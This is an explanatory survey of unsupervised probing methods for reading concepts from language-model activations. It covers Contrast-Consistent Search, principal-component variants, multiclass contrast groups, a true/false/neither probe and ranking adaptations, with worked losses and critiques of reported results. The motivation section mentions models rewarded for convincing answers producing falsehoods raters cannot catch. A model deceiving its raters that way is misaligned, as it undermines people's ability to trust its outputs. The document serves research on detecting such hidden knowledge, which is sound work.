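# Unsupervised probing for concepts with several values and for several concepts at once

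## Probes, contrast pairs and the binary method being extended

Unsupervised probing is a family of methods for reading a concept, such as whether a statement is true, from a neural network's internal state without labelled examples. Most of the work concerns large language models, and most of it handles one yes-or-no concept at a time. The best-known method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), dates from 2022 and is also limited to a single yes-or-no concept. But many concepts have more than two values, such as the answer to a four-option question or which of some two hundred countries a city is in. A sentence can also involve several concepts at once, since it may be true or false and also affirmative or negated. A small number of papers try to extend the binary method to these cases, still without labels.

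### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it computes a vector of numbers, the activation, which has 4,096 entries in a mid-sized model such as GPT-J. Write $\phi(x)$ for the activation that a text $x$ produces at some chosen layer and position. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the entries of $\phi(x)$, adds a constant, and squashes the result into a number between 0 and 1:

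$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \phi(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights $\theta$ form a vector of the same length as the activation, so a trained probe is a direction in activation space plus a threshold. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes to study what the intermediate layers of a network contribute, and found that a linear boundary separated the classes increasingly well in deeper layers. The method has changed little since. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding vulnerabilities in code, describes the usual setup for language models, in which a small classifier after each layer takes the activation as input and predicts a simple known property, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

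Supervised training needs a label $a_i \in \{0,1\}$ for every text $x_i$. Logistic regression then picks the $\theta$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy

$$L_{\text{sup}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[a_i \log p(x_i) + (1-a_i)\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

which is small when the probe gives high probabilities to texts with label 1 and low ones to texts with label 0. High accuracy on texts held back from training means that a weighted sum of the activation is enough to recover the labels. Whether the network itself makes any use of that direction is a separate matter.

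### Why do without labels

A supervised probe learns the annotators' version of a concept. If the annotators share a misconception, the best-fitting direction tracks that misconception, and the probe's accuracy will not reveal it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which introduced CCS, starts from a related worry about training. A model that imitates human text may reproduce human errors, and a model that people reward for convincing answers may produce false ones that the raters cannot catch. The activations might still carry the right answer in such cases. In a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns suggests that label-free methods scale better than supervised ones and may one day recover beliefs that go beyond what people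 know.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, still argue for studying unsupervised methods because human feedback gets less reliable as tasks get harder. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, make the more modest and more defensible claim that a label-free probe does not assume that the model's truth-values agree with those of human annotators.

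Researchers throughout the field train these probes without labels but score them against labels. The published accuracies therefore come only from cases where people already have the answers, and they give little evidence about the cases that motivate the work. Burns and colleagues also state that a linear CCS probe requires a direction that separates true inputs from false ones well enough that a supervised probe would find it if labels existed.

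### CCS, step by step

The method begins with a contrast pair, $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$. These are two copies of a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the first followed by the answer "Yes" and the second by "No". Exactly one of the two texts is true, and the method uses no label showing which. Any two mutually exclusive answers work, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. Burns and colleagues ran both texts through the model and, by default, took the activation of the last token in the last layer.

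Next comes normalisation, a small step on which a good deal depends. The two activations differ in two obvious ways: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. The ending makes a large difference to the last token's activation and would swamp everything else. So the method computes the average activation $\mu^+$ of all the "Yes" texts and the average $\mu^-$ of all the "No" texts, and subtracts each from its own side:

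$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations, but they regard the scaling as inessential.

A toy model illustrates the subtraction. Suppose the "Yes" activation is $e + s_i t$ and the "No" activation is $-e - s_i t$, where the vectors $e$ and $t$ represent the ending and truth, and $s_i$ is $+1$ if "Yes" is the right answer and $-1$ otherwise. When half the questions have the answer "Yes", the $s_i$ average to zero, so $\mu^+$ equals $e$ and the subtraction leaves only the truth component, $s_i t$. If every question has the answer "Yes", $\mu^+$ equals $e + t$, so the subtraction also removes the truth component and leaves zero.

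The method therefore seems to need a balanced training set, and Burns and colleagues balanced theirs. Canavan and colleagues tested unbalanced training sets, using Llama 3.1 8B and correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. Training only on correct solutions made CCS markedly worse, as the toy model predicts. Training only on incorrect solutions left its performance unchanged or slightly improved it. The toy model does not predict this result, and Canavan and colleagues call it surprising.

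The probe is the sigmoid formula from above, applied to the normalised activations. Write $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ for its outputs on the two texts. If these are probabilities of being true, they should add up to one, and CCS penalises any departure from that:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \big[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\big]^2$$

This consistency loss has a useless solution. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text satisfies it perfectly. So Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which is small only when at least one of the two outputs is near zero:

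$$L_{\text{conf}} = \min\{p_i^+, p_i^-\}^2$$

CCS minimises the sum of the two loss terms, averaged over all pairs. Burns and colleagues ran gradient descent from ten random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest loss. Selecting the probe this way also needs no labels.

Suppose each activation has two entries, with $(4.1, 0.3)$ for the "Yes" text and $(-3.7, 0.4)$ for the "No" text, and the averages are $\mu^+ = (3.0, 0.1)$ and $\mu^- = (-3.0, 0.2)$. The large first entries mostly reflect whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". Subtracting the averages leaves $(1.1, 0.2)$ and $(-0.7, 0.2)$. A probe with $\theta = (2, 0)$ and $b = 0$ then gives $p^+ = \sigma(2.2) \approx 0.9$ and $p^- = \sigma(-1.4) \approx 0.2$. The consistency loss is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$ and the confidence loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, for a total of 0.05. The table compares this with other outputs a probe might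 produce for the same pair.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | CCS loss | CCS loss, symmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The confidence loss is also not enough on its own, because a probe that calls everything false brings it to zero, as the row of zeros shows. The row with 0.4 twice has a total loss of 0.2, the lowest possible for a probe that ignores its input. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) compared trained CCS probes with this baseline and found that they sometimes had a higher loss on held-out pairs, because they had overfitted and gave confident but inconsistent answers. Their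 accuracy was still often high.

The guesses in the rows with 0.4 and 0.6 are equally inconsistent and equally unsure, but the original loss is twice as large for 0.6. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) corrected this bias toward lower probabilities with a symmetric loss in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Schouten and Bloem adopted this loss and write its confidence term as $\min\{p^+, p^-, 1-p^+, 1-p^-\}^2$. The last column of the table uses this version.

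To answer a question after training, CCS averages the two estimates of the probability that "Yes" is right:

$$\tilde p_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_i^+ + (1 - p_i^-)\big)$$

In the worked pair this gives 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, noticed how much drops out of this rule. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p_i^+ > p_i^-$. The sigmoid always increases, and both sides contain the same $b$, so the condition reduces to

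$$\theta^\top\big(\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)\big) > 0$$

The answer depends only on the difference between the two activations, so the threshold $b$ has no effect on it, and true and false texts need not fall on opposite sides of any boundary. Fry and colleagues also advise against reading the outputs as probabilities. On one set of questions, the CCS outputs for UnifiedQA's encoder looked far more confident than those for its decoder, but accuracy was 52% for the encoder and 98% for the decoder.

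### The same thing with principal components

If the answer depends only on differences within pairs, one might look for a direction in those differences directly. Burns and colleagues tried this too. Contrastive representation clustering by top principal component, or CRC-TPC, forms $d_i = \tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$ for each pair and takes the direction of unit length along which these differences vary most:

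$$w = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w^\top d_i)^2$$

The method predicts "Yes" when $w^\top d_i > 0$. This is the decision rule of CCS with $w$ in place of $\theta$, so the two methods differ only in how they choose the direction. A standard routine finds $w$ in a single run, without a random starting point.

The objectives are also closer than they look. Each term of the sum expands to

$$(w^\top d_i)^2 = \big(w^\top\tilde\phi(x_i^+)\big)^2 + \big(w^\top\tilde\phi(x_i^-)\big)^2 - 2\,\big(w^\top\tilde\phi(x_i^+)\big)\big(w^\top\tilde\phi(x_i^-)\big)$$

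The first two parts are large when the projections are extreme, which corresponds to confidence. The third adds to the total when the projections have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency.

Fry and colleagues compared several label-free objectives on five datasets and four sets of activations. CCS averaged 71.1% and principal components 73.1%, against 63.9% for random probes and 86.7% for supervised ones. They concluded that CCS works because of the contrast pairs and that the particular loss is not essential. That seems right as a rule, but Schouten and Bloem found an exception. CRC-TPC did about as well as CCS on activations from the answer token, but when they used the full stop after it, CRC-TPC fell to 51% on a dataset of statements about cities, where the median CCS probe scored 98%. How well the top component of the differences works depends on how prominent the concept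 is at that position.

### Which end means "true"

Reversing a good CCS direction, by replacing $\theta$ and $b$ with $-\theta$ and $-b$, turns every output $p$ into $1-p$, as in the first two rows of the table. The two probes have exactly the same symmetric loss, even though they give opposite answers to every question. The original loss differs a little between them, but only because it is biased towards low outputs, which has nothing to do with truth. CRC-TPC has the same problem without any such bias, since $w$ and $-w$ capture identical variance. Both methods sort the questions into two groups but do not determine which group has the answer "Yes".

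Burns and colleagues sketched a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. Take one statement from each group. One is true and the other is false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. If the model handles such combinations, the group in which the probe puts each joint statement shows which group is which. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang applied this idea, using conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

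Most evaluations instead take the shortcut of using labels to choose the orientation. Burns and colleagues scored both orientations against the test labels and reported the better one. Canavan and colleagues orient their unsupervised probes in whichever direction ranks true claims above false ones more often. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fabricated answers, includes CCS among its detectors and uses training labels only to decide whether to flip the CCS score.

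The shortcut passes only one bit of information from the labels to the probe, but it means that no probe can score below 50% and that a probe with random weights will usually score above it. Roger found that random probes averaged about 75% on some of the easier datasets. Comparing a label-free probe with 50% instead of with random probes therefore makes the method look better than it is. With more than two values, there are more ways to match groups to names, so the same shortcut passes more information from the labels.

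### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models current around 2022 on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, textual entailment, story completion and question answering, with about nine phrasings of each task. They compared CCS with zero-shot answers, in which the model picks the answer it gives the higher probability, and with a calibrated variant that shifts the cut-off so that half the predictions fall on each side. As a ceiling, they used logistic regression trained with labels on the same activations. The figures are average accuracies in per cent, and the mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

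| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60.1 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 87.9 | 62.8 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| CRC-TPC | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Logistic regression | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

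The main result was that CCS beat calibrated zero-shot answers by four points on average. Much of that average comes from T5, where the gain was nearly 13 points. Across the other four models it averaged just under two, and on RoBERTa CCS did worse than calibrated zero-shot. CCS trailed logistic regression by more than twelve points. Its accuracy varied less with the phrasing of the task, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot.

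Burns and colleagues also prefixed the questions with a series of absurdly wrong answers. For UnifiedQA, this cut calibrated zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looks like the scenario that motivated the method, in which a model's output is wrong but its activations still represent the right answer. However, most of the other models were robust to the prefix. A prefix of correct answers also had much the same effect, so Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the unusual format may have caused the drop.

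CCS remains unreliable on later models. Schouten and Bloem trained it on Llama-2-7b (2023) from 30 random starts per dataset, using the answer token. It reached 99% accuracy or more on simple statements about comparisons, translations and cities, but 54% on a textual entailment dataset, barely above chance. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that CCS often performs poorly even on generic factual questions, with only 70 of 100 runs reaching 90% accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues showed that a run that reaches low loss may have learned a concept other than truth.

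### Two ways to go beyond one binary concept

Burns and colleagues listed generalisation beyond yes-no questions among the open problems. It splits into two problems that are easy to confuse.

A multi-valued concept is a single variable with $K$ possible values, of which exactly one holds. The topic of a news article is an example. Among the ten datasets that Burns and colleagues used, AG News has four topics (world politics, sports, business, and science and technology) and DBpedia has fourteen. To make these datasets fit CCS, they reduced each article's options to the correct topic and a randomly chosen wrong one, in random order. This works, but building the pairs requires labels, because the correct topic must be among the options. It also makes the task easier, since a random guess is right half the time instead of a quarter or a fourteenth of the time.

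One could instead put a separate yes-no question for each topic. Then nothing ties the answers together, and a probe may give 0.8 to sports and 0.7 to business for the same article. What the binary method lacks is the constraint

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{i,k} = 1$$

over all $K$ versions of the text, which for $K = 2$ is the condition behind the consistency loss.

The other problem is multi-variable probing, which looks for $M$ distinct variables in the same activations. Schouten and Bloem study truth together with polarity, which is whether a statement is affirmative or negated. "Grass is green" is true and affirmative, "grass is not green" is false and negated, "grass is purple" is false and affirmative, and "grass is not purple" is true and negated. All four combinations occur, and the probability that a statement is true need not sum to one with the probability that it is affirmative. Each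 variable has its own two values and its own consistency condition. Unlike a probe for a single variable, a probe for both must find two directions and keep them distinct.

Formally, the second problem can pass for the first. Code each binary variable as $z_m \in \{0,1\}$ and number the combinations by

$$k = \sum_{m=1}^{M} z_m\, 2^{m-1}$$

Each combination gets a unique number from 0 to $2^M - 1$, so the $M$ variables can be treated as one variable with $2^M$ values, exactly one of which holds for any text. For truth and polarity, those values are the four kinds of sentence about grass. A method for multi-valued concepts therefore applies unchanged, and the separate probabilities can be recovered by adding joint ones. For example, the probability of "true" is the probability of "true and affirmative" plus that of "true and negated". The joint probabilities also show how the variables depend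 on each other. If "true" and "affirmative" each have probability 0.5, the four combinations might have probability 0.25 each, or two might have 0.5 and the other two 0. The separate probabilities are the same in both cases.

The joint coding loses the structure of the original variables. It treats "true and affirmative" and "true and negated" as two unrelated values and does not record that they share a truth-value. A label-free method that finds the four groups can assign the four names to them in $4! = 24$ ways. If it found two binary variables instead, there would be only eight possibilities, which come from swapping the two variables and flipping either or both. With three binary variables, the counts are 40,320 for the joint coding and 48 for separate variables.

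A general linear classifier over $2^M$ values also needs more directions, up to $2^M - 1$, whereas separate probes need $M$. For truth and polarity, the third direction encodes whether the two variables agree, which the model may or may not represent.

Ten binary variables have 1,024 joint values, more than the 1,000 examples that Burns and colleagues drew from most of their datasets, so some combinations would have no examples. A joint probe would also therefore have nothing from which to learn those combinations, while ten separate probes could still give an answer for them by reading each variable in turn.

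## One concept with more than two values

The values of a concept can be unordered, like the topics of news articles, or ordered, like the ranks of countries by size. Researchers adapted CCS to both kinds in 2023, but neither adaptation has become widely used. Label-free probing still mostly converts questions with several possible answers into questions with two.

### Cutting the question down to two answers

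Burns and colleagues did this with their topic datasets. Their prompt gives the article and then two topics, labelled "Choice 1" and "Choice 2". One member of the contrast pair ends in "choice 1" and the other in "choice 2". The probe therefore learns which position holds the right topic, rather than a direction for a particular topic such as sports or business.

Choosing the two topics requires labels, so a user without labels would have to run all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs of the $K$ topics. AG News has four topics and therefore six pairs, three of which contain only wrong topics for any given text. DBpedia has fourteen classes and 91 pairs, 78 of which contain only wrong ones. Both statements in such a pair are false, so a truth probe should give both a low probability, but CCS trains the two probabilities to sum to one. This might still work if the model represents which of two wrong topics fits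 better, but the probe would then measure fit rather than truth.

Recent work still usually allows only two answers. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package with two unsupervised methods, CCS and VINC, which is related to CRC-TPC. Both methods work on pairs of statements. The 2026 tests by Canavan and colleagues also allow only two possible predictions.

### Contrast groups and the sum-to-one loss

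*Adapting the Contrast-Consistent Search Method to Multiclass Classification*, a 2023 Stanford student project by Zancaneli, Hernández and Pfeffer, replaces the contrast pair with a contrast group. For a question with $K$ options, the group has $K$ copies of the question, each ending in a different option letter, so exactly one of the $K$ texts is true. The students first appended only the letter, but later added a sentence before it to make clear that the letter is being given as the correct answer.

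The rest follows binary CCS closely. They normalised the activations separately for each option, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. One linear probe with a sigmoid then gives each text a probability $p_{i,k}$ of being true, and the option with the highest probability is the answer. The loss again has a consistency term and a confidence term:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \Big[1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{i,k}\Big]^2, \qquad L_{\text{conf}} = \Big[-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{i,k}\log p_{i,k}\Big]^2$$

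For $K=2$, the consistency term is the same as in binary CCS. The confidence term is new and squares an entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The table shows both terms for some possible outputs on a four-option question whose right answer is A, using natural logarithms and counting $0 \log 0$ as zero.

| Outputs for A, B, C, D | Sum | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
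|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

The consistency term alone allows any outputs that sum to one, including 0.25 for each of four options. The confidence term alone allows any mix of zeros and ones, including all zeros. Together they are lowest when one option gets 1 and the others get 0, which is the result Zancaneli and colleagues wanted.

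Away from that minimum, the loss behaves oddly. A probe that ignores its input does best by giving every option about 0.02, for a loss of 0.94. A probe that gives the right answer 0.7 and spreads the rest evenly has a loss of 0.88, only slightly better than rejecting every option. A coin toss between A and B has a lower loss than either. The outputs come from separate sigmoids and need not sum to one, so the "entropy" of four tiny numbers is also tiny. A softmax, which divides each option's exponentiated score by the total for the group, would force the sum to one and prevent the probe from rejecting every option.

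A probe that answered A to every question would also have zero loss. The normalisation makes the weighted sum $\theta^\top\tilde\phi$ average zero over the questions for every option, so a linear probe cannot favour one letter on every question. It can still learn a rule other than truth. If the activations have a direction for the longest option, a probe that always picks the longest option also gets a loss near zero. Farquhar and colleagues' objection to binary CCS, that low loss does not show which concept a probe has learned, fully applies here.

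The sum-to-one condition does solve one problem of the binary method, whose loss does not determine which end of the probe means "true". Reversing a four-option probe turns the first row of the table into the last and raises the loss from 0 to 4. Because only one text in each group is true, the loss can fix the orientation without labels when there are three or more options. With the orientation fixed, accuracy can fall below chance.

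### What multiclass CCS achieved

Zancaneli and colleagues used four datasets of multiple-choice questions: RACE (reading comprehension from English exams in China), ARC (school science), SWAG (predicting what happens next in a described situation) and Cosmos QA (inferring what everyday stories leave unstated). Chance accuracy is 0.25. They mostly used small models such as GPT-2 and DistilBERT, because limits on their cloud computing account ruled out several of the larger models that Burns and colleagues had used. Except where noted in the table, they used 1,000 examples, kept a quarter for testing and averaged two runs.

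| Setting | Multiclass CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mean of four datasets | 0.233 | 0.268 |
| Six models on RACE, mean | 0.259 | 0.296 |
| Six models on ARC, mean | 0.255 | 0.295 |
| Four models fine-tuned on the datasets, mean | 0.257 | 0.315 |
| Five model-dataset combinations, 5,000 examples, mean | 0.246 | 0.311 |
| DeBERTa on RACE | 0.320 | 0.436 |
| DeBERTa on RACE, 5,000 examples | 0.276 | 0.512 |
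| DeBERTa on RACE, best settings | 0.362 | 0.436 |

On average the method performs at chance. The models may be largely responsible, because logistic regression trained with labels is barely better in most rows. If a supervised probe cannot find the answer in the activations, CCS cannot either, so the results are informative only where logistic regression did well. With 1,000 examples and default settings, logistic regression scored above 0.4 only for DeBERTa on RACE, DeBERTa on ARC, and a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on RACE. Multiclass CCS scored 0.32, 0.24 and 0.26 in those cases, so it picked up part of the signal in the first case and missed it in the other two.

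The best result, 0.362, came from DeBERTa on RACE after Zancaneli and colleagues cut the weight of the confidence term to 0.3 and raised the number of random starts to 25. The lower weight makes sense given the odd behaviour described above, because it reduces the loss of the 0.7 answer to 0.27, while the best probe that ignores its input still has a loss of about 0.54. But the original weight of 1 worked best on the other two model-dataset combinations they tried. Dropping the confidence term gave between 0.20 and 0.23 on all three.

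There are good reasons to distrust the 0.362. It is the highest of more than forty settings, and Zancaneli and colleagues chose between settings by accuracy, which requires labels. With 250 test questions, an accuracy near chance has a standard error of almost three percentage points. The results are erratic across different numbers of random starts: 0.356 with ten, 0.264 with fifteen and 0.362 with 25. Logistic regression does not use the CCS loss, yet its accuracy moved between 0.392 and 0.468 as they changed the weights of that loss, which gives an idea of the noise. And for 25 starts at a learning rate of 0.01, their stated default, one table has 0.362 and the next has 0.284. Either the first figure comes from a different learning rate, or the same setting produced two results eight points apart.

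In the abstract, Zancaneli and colleagues report "a noteworthy accuracy of 0.436" for their method, but the highest result for multiclass CCS in any of their experiments is 0.362, and 0.436 is the logistic regression result beside it. Their analysis section, including a table that compares the method with published systems, gives its best performance as 43.2%, about the same as an older reading-comprehension system with 43.3%. In the experimental results, 43.2% also appears only for logistic regression. They most likely read from the wrong row. With the correct figure, the method scores seven points below the older system.

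Another variant runs binary CCS once per option. For option A, the contrast pair consists of a statement that the correct answer is "A" and a statement that it is not "A". The method gives each option a probability of being correct and selects the option with the highest. This variant reached 0.296, compared with 0.362 for the contrast groups. It drops the condition that the options' probabilities sum to one, which had fixed the probe's orientation. A reversed probe would pick the least plausible option, and if every option has its own probe, each of the four can come out reversed.

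The table with this result lists logistic regression at 0.706, far above its best score elsewhere, 0.512. The two numbers may not measure the same thing. If 0.706 is the share of correct yes-no judgements about single options, it is worse than always answering "no", which would score 0.75. If it is four-way accuracy, wording the options as separate statements greatly helped the supervised probe but did not help CCS.

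### One value against another, or against the rest

With a contrast group, a probe uses one direction, for truth, to judge $K$ texts. This works for exam questions, but it does not identify a concept's value in an ordinary text with no candidate answer attached. For example, a probe needs directions for the languages themselves to identify a sentence's language from its activation alone.

Let $v_k$ be the average activation of texts with value $k$. A pairwise contrast takes the direction $v_k - v_m$ between two values. A one-against-rest contrast takes the direction from the average of all other values to $v_k$. A concept with $K$ values has $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise directions and $K$ one-against-rest directions.

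| Number of values | Pairwise | One against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 14 | 91 | 14 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 200 |

Most of the pairwise directions are redundant, since $v_1 - v_3$ is the sum of $v_1 - v_2$ and $v_2 - v_3$. Both constructions span the same space of at most $K-1$ dimensions, but their scores mean different things. A direction from English to French separates those two languages, but a German sentence could have any score on it.

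In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared the two constructions on ten language models with between 70 million and 9 billion parameters. Their contrasts change one word in a fixed context, such as "she" to "he". Their features are supervised, because they know which value each example has. On the tasks that allow both constructions, one-against-rest features generally did as well as pairwise ones. Two of the six methods detected the concept better with one-against-rest features, and one was worse at changing the model's behaviour.

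This favours one-against-rest, but none of the tasks has more than three values, and with three values both constructions need three directions. With fourteen values, one-against-rest needs 14 directions and pairwise needs 91, and the comparison does not show whether the 14 would work as well as the 91.

The same choice comes up inside a contrast group, where no labels are available. In the toy model from the binary case, suppose that each option is right equally often and that normalisation leaves only truth, along a vector $t$. The true text then has the activation $(1 - 1/K)\,t$ and each false one has $-t/K$. Subtracting one text from another gives $t$ or $-t$ when one of them is true, and zero when both are false. With four options, half the pairs give zero. Subtracting the average of the other texts gives $t$ for the true text and $-t/(K-1)$ for every false one, so all $K$ contrasts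 carry some signal. The one large value and several small, opposite ones create the same imbalance that fixes the orientation in multiclass CCS.

### True, false and neither

Truth itself may have a third value. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) defines truth relative to what a model has learned. A statement is true for the model if the model's knowledge gives it a probability above some threshold, false if its negation has a probability above that threshold, and neither if both fall short.

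Binary CCS has no separate value for such statements. If the probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to one, "neither" can only be represented as 0.5 for both. The consistency loss is zero for this output, but the confidence loss penalises it and pushes the probe towards true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also reject the idea that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis. They point out that an output of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the model may be unsure or the probe may be unable to separate the statements.

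Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe is supervised. It is trained on statements labelled true, false or neither, and takes every token in a sentence as input. A support vector machine, a linear classifier, first finds the tokens that best distinguish one class of sentences from the others. Only tokens in the part of the sentence that determines its label can count as positive, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". A second classifier then trains on those tokens. They do this three times, for true against the rest, false against the rest and neither against the rest, and combine the three scores with a softmax.

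They tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For the third class they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so that no model could have learned the answer. They also adapted three binary probes by labelling a statement "neither" when the probe did not select exactly one of the two answers. These probes often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence. Both the new probe and a plain three-class support vector machine did much better, and the new probe also generalized better to statements on other subjects.

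The third class is harder to interpret. A model may process made-up names differently because they are made up, and a probe could detect that difference without detecting anything about truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the synthetic statements need further validation as stand-ins for real gaps in knowledge. A fairer test would use real but obscure cities.

They also conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. Their evidence is that the "true" and "false" directions of the probes are not exact opposites. They measured this with the effective rank, which would be 1 for a single axis and 2 for two perpendicular directions of equal weight, and found 1.93 for their probe and 1.73 for the plain support vector machine. But one-against-rest training can produce this result by itself. Suppose that true statements lie at $t$, false ones at exactly $-t$, and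 the invented ones at $n$, perpendicular to $t$. The one-against-rest directions between class averages are then

$$t - \tfrac{1}{2}(-t + n) = \tfrac{3}{2}t - \tfrac{1}{2}n \qquad\text{and}\qquad -t - \tfrac{1}{2}(t + n) = -\tfrac{3}{2}t - \tfrac{1}{2}n$$

Both directions contain $-\tfrac{1}{2}n$, because both have to exclude the third class. If $n$ is three times as long as $t$, the two directions are perpendicular, even though truth and falsehood are exact opposites in this example. A support vector machine does not use class averages, but it also has to exclude the third class. We therefore cannot tell from the angle between the directions whether truth and falsehood share an axis.

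A label-free version would need new consistency conditions. A statement should be "true" with the same probability as its negation is "false", both should have the same probability of "neither", and the three probabilities for each statement should sum to one. A probe that assigns "neither" a probability of one for every statement meets all of these conditions. The confidence term, which rules out the useless solution in binary CCS, would favor this one.

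### Ordered values

Rankings offer more structure. If Russia is larger than India and India is larger than Belgium, then Russia is larger than Belgium. Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, adapted CCS to rankings as Contrast-Consistent Ranking (CCR). They changed the prompt first, then the loss and finally the probe.

The pairwise version uses ordinary CCS and changes only the prompt, which becomes a question about whether one item in a pair is larger than the other, followed by "Yes" or "No". A single list can serve as the training set, since eight items already make 28 pairs. However, the number of texts grows with the square of the number of items, and the answers may be circular, with Russia above India, India above Belgium and Belgium above Russia. Stoehr and colleagues ranked the items by counting how many comparisons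 each one wins.

The pointwise version needs only one text per item, such as "The size of Russia is" followed by a placeholder for the missing word. The probe turns the activation at the placeholder into a score $s_n$ between 0 and 1. Ranking the items by their scores cannot produce a circular order. However, the texts for Russia and Belgium differ in everything that distinguishes the two countries, not only in size, whereas the two texts in an original contrast pair differ in a single respect.

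The CCS loss does not suit these scores. Stoehr and colleagues object that it forces a choice between 0 and 1, although the distances between items in a ranking can vary. The problem is worse with three items, because all three scores must be 0.5 if every pair must sum to one. The total loss over the three pairs is 0.75 for this useless answer, the same as for the sensible scores 1, 0.5 and 0.

So they replaced the loss. Their margin loss takes two items and, after simplification, comes to

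$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max\big(0,\; m - |s_A - s_B|\big)$$

with $m = 0.2$. It is zero when the two scores are at least 0.2 apart, in whichever order. Scores of 0.9 for Russia, 0.6 for India and 0.1 for Belgium satisfy it for all three pairs. With more than five items, the scores no longer fit between 0 and 1 at this spacing, and many of the lists that Stoehr and colleagues used are longer.

Their triplet loss takes each of the three items in turn as an anchor and requires its distances to the other two to differ by at least 0.2. The scores above also pass this test. With India as the anchor, for example, Russia is 0.3 away and Belgium 0.5. Evenly spaced scores such as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 fail because the middle item is equally far from both ends. The triplet loss did best in the experiments, although even spacing is a strange thing to penalise in a ranking.

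The listwise version changes the probe too. It keeps one weight vector but has $K$ thresholds, one for each rank, so that item $n$ gets $K$ scores

$$s_n^k = \sigma(\theta^\top x_n + b_k), \qquad b_1 \ge b_2 \ge \dots \ge b_K$$

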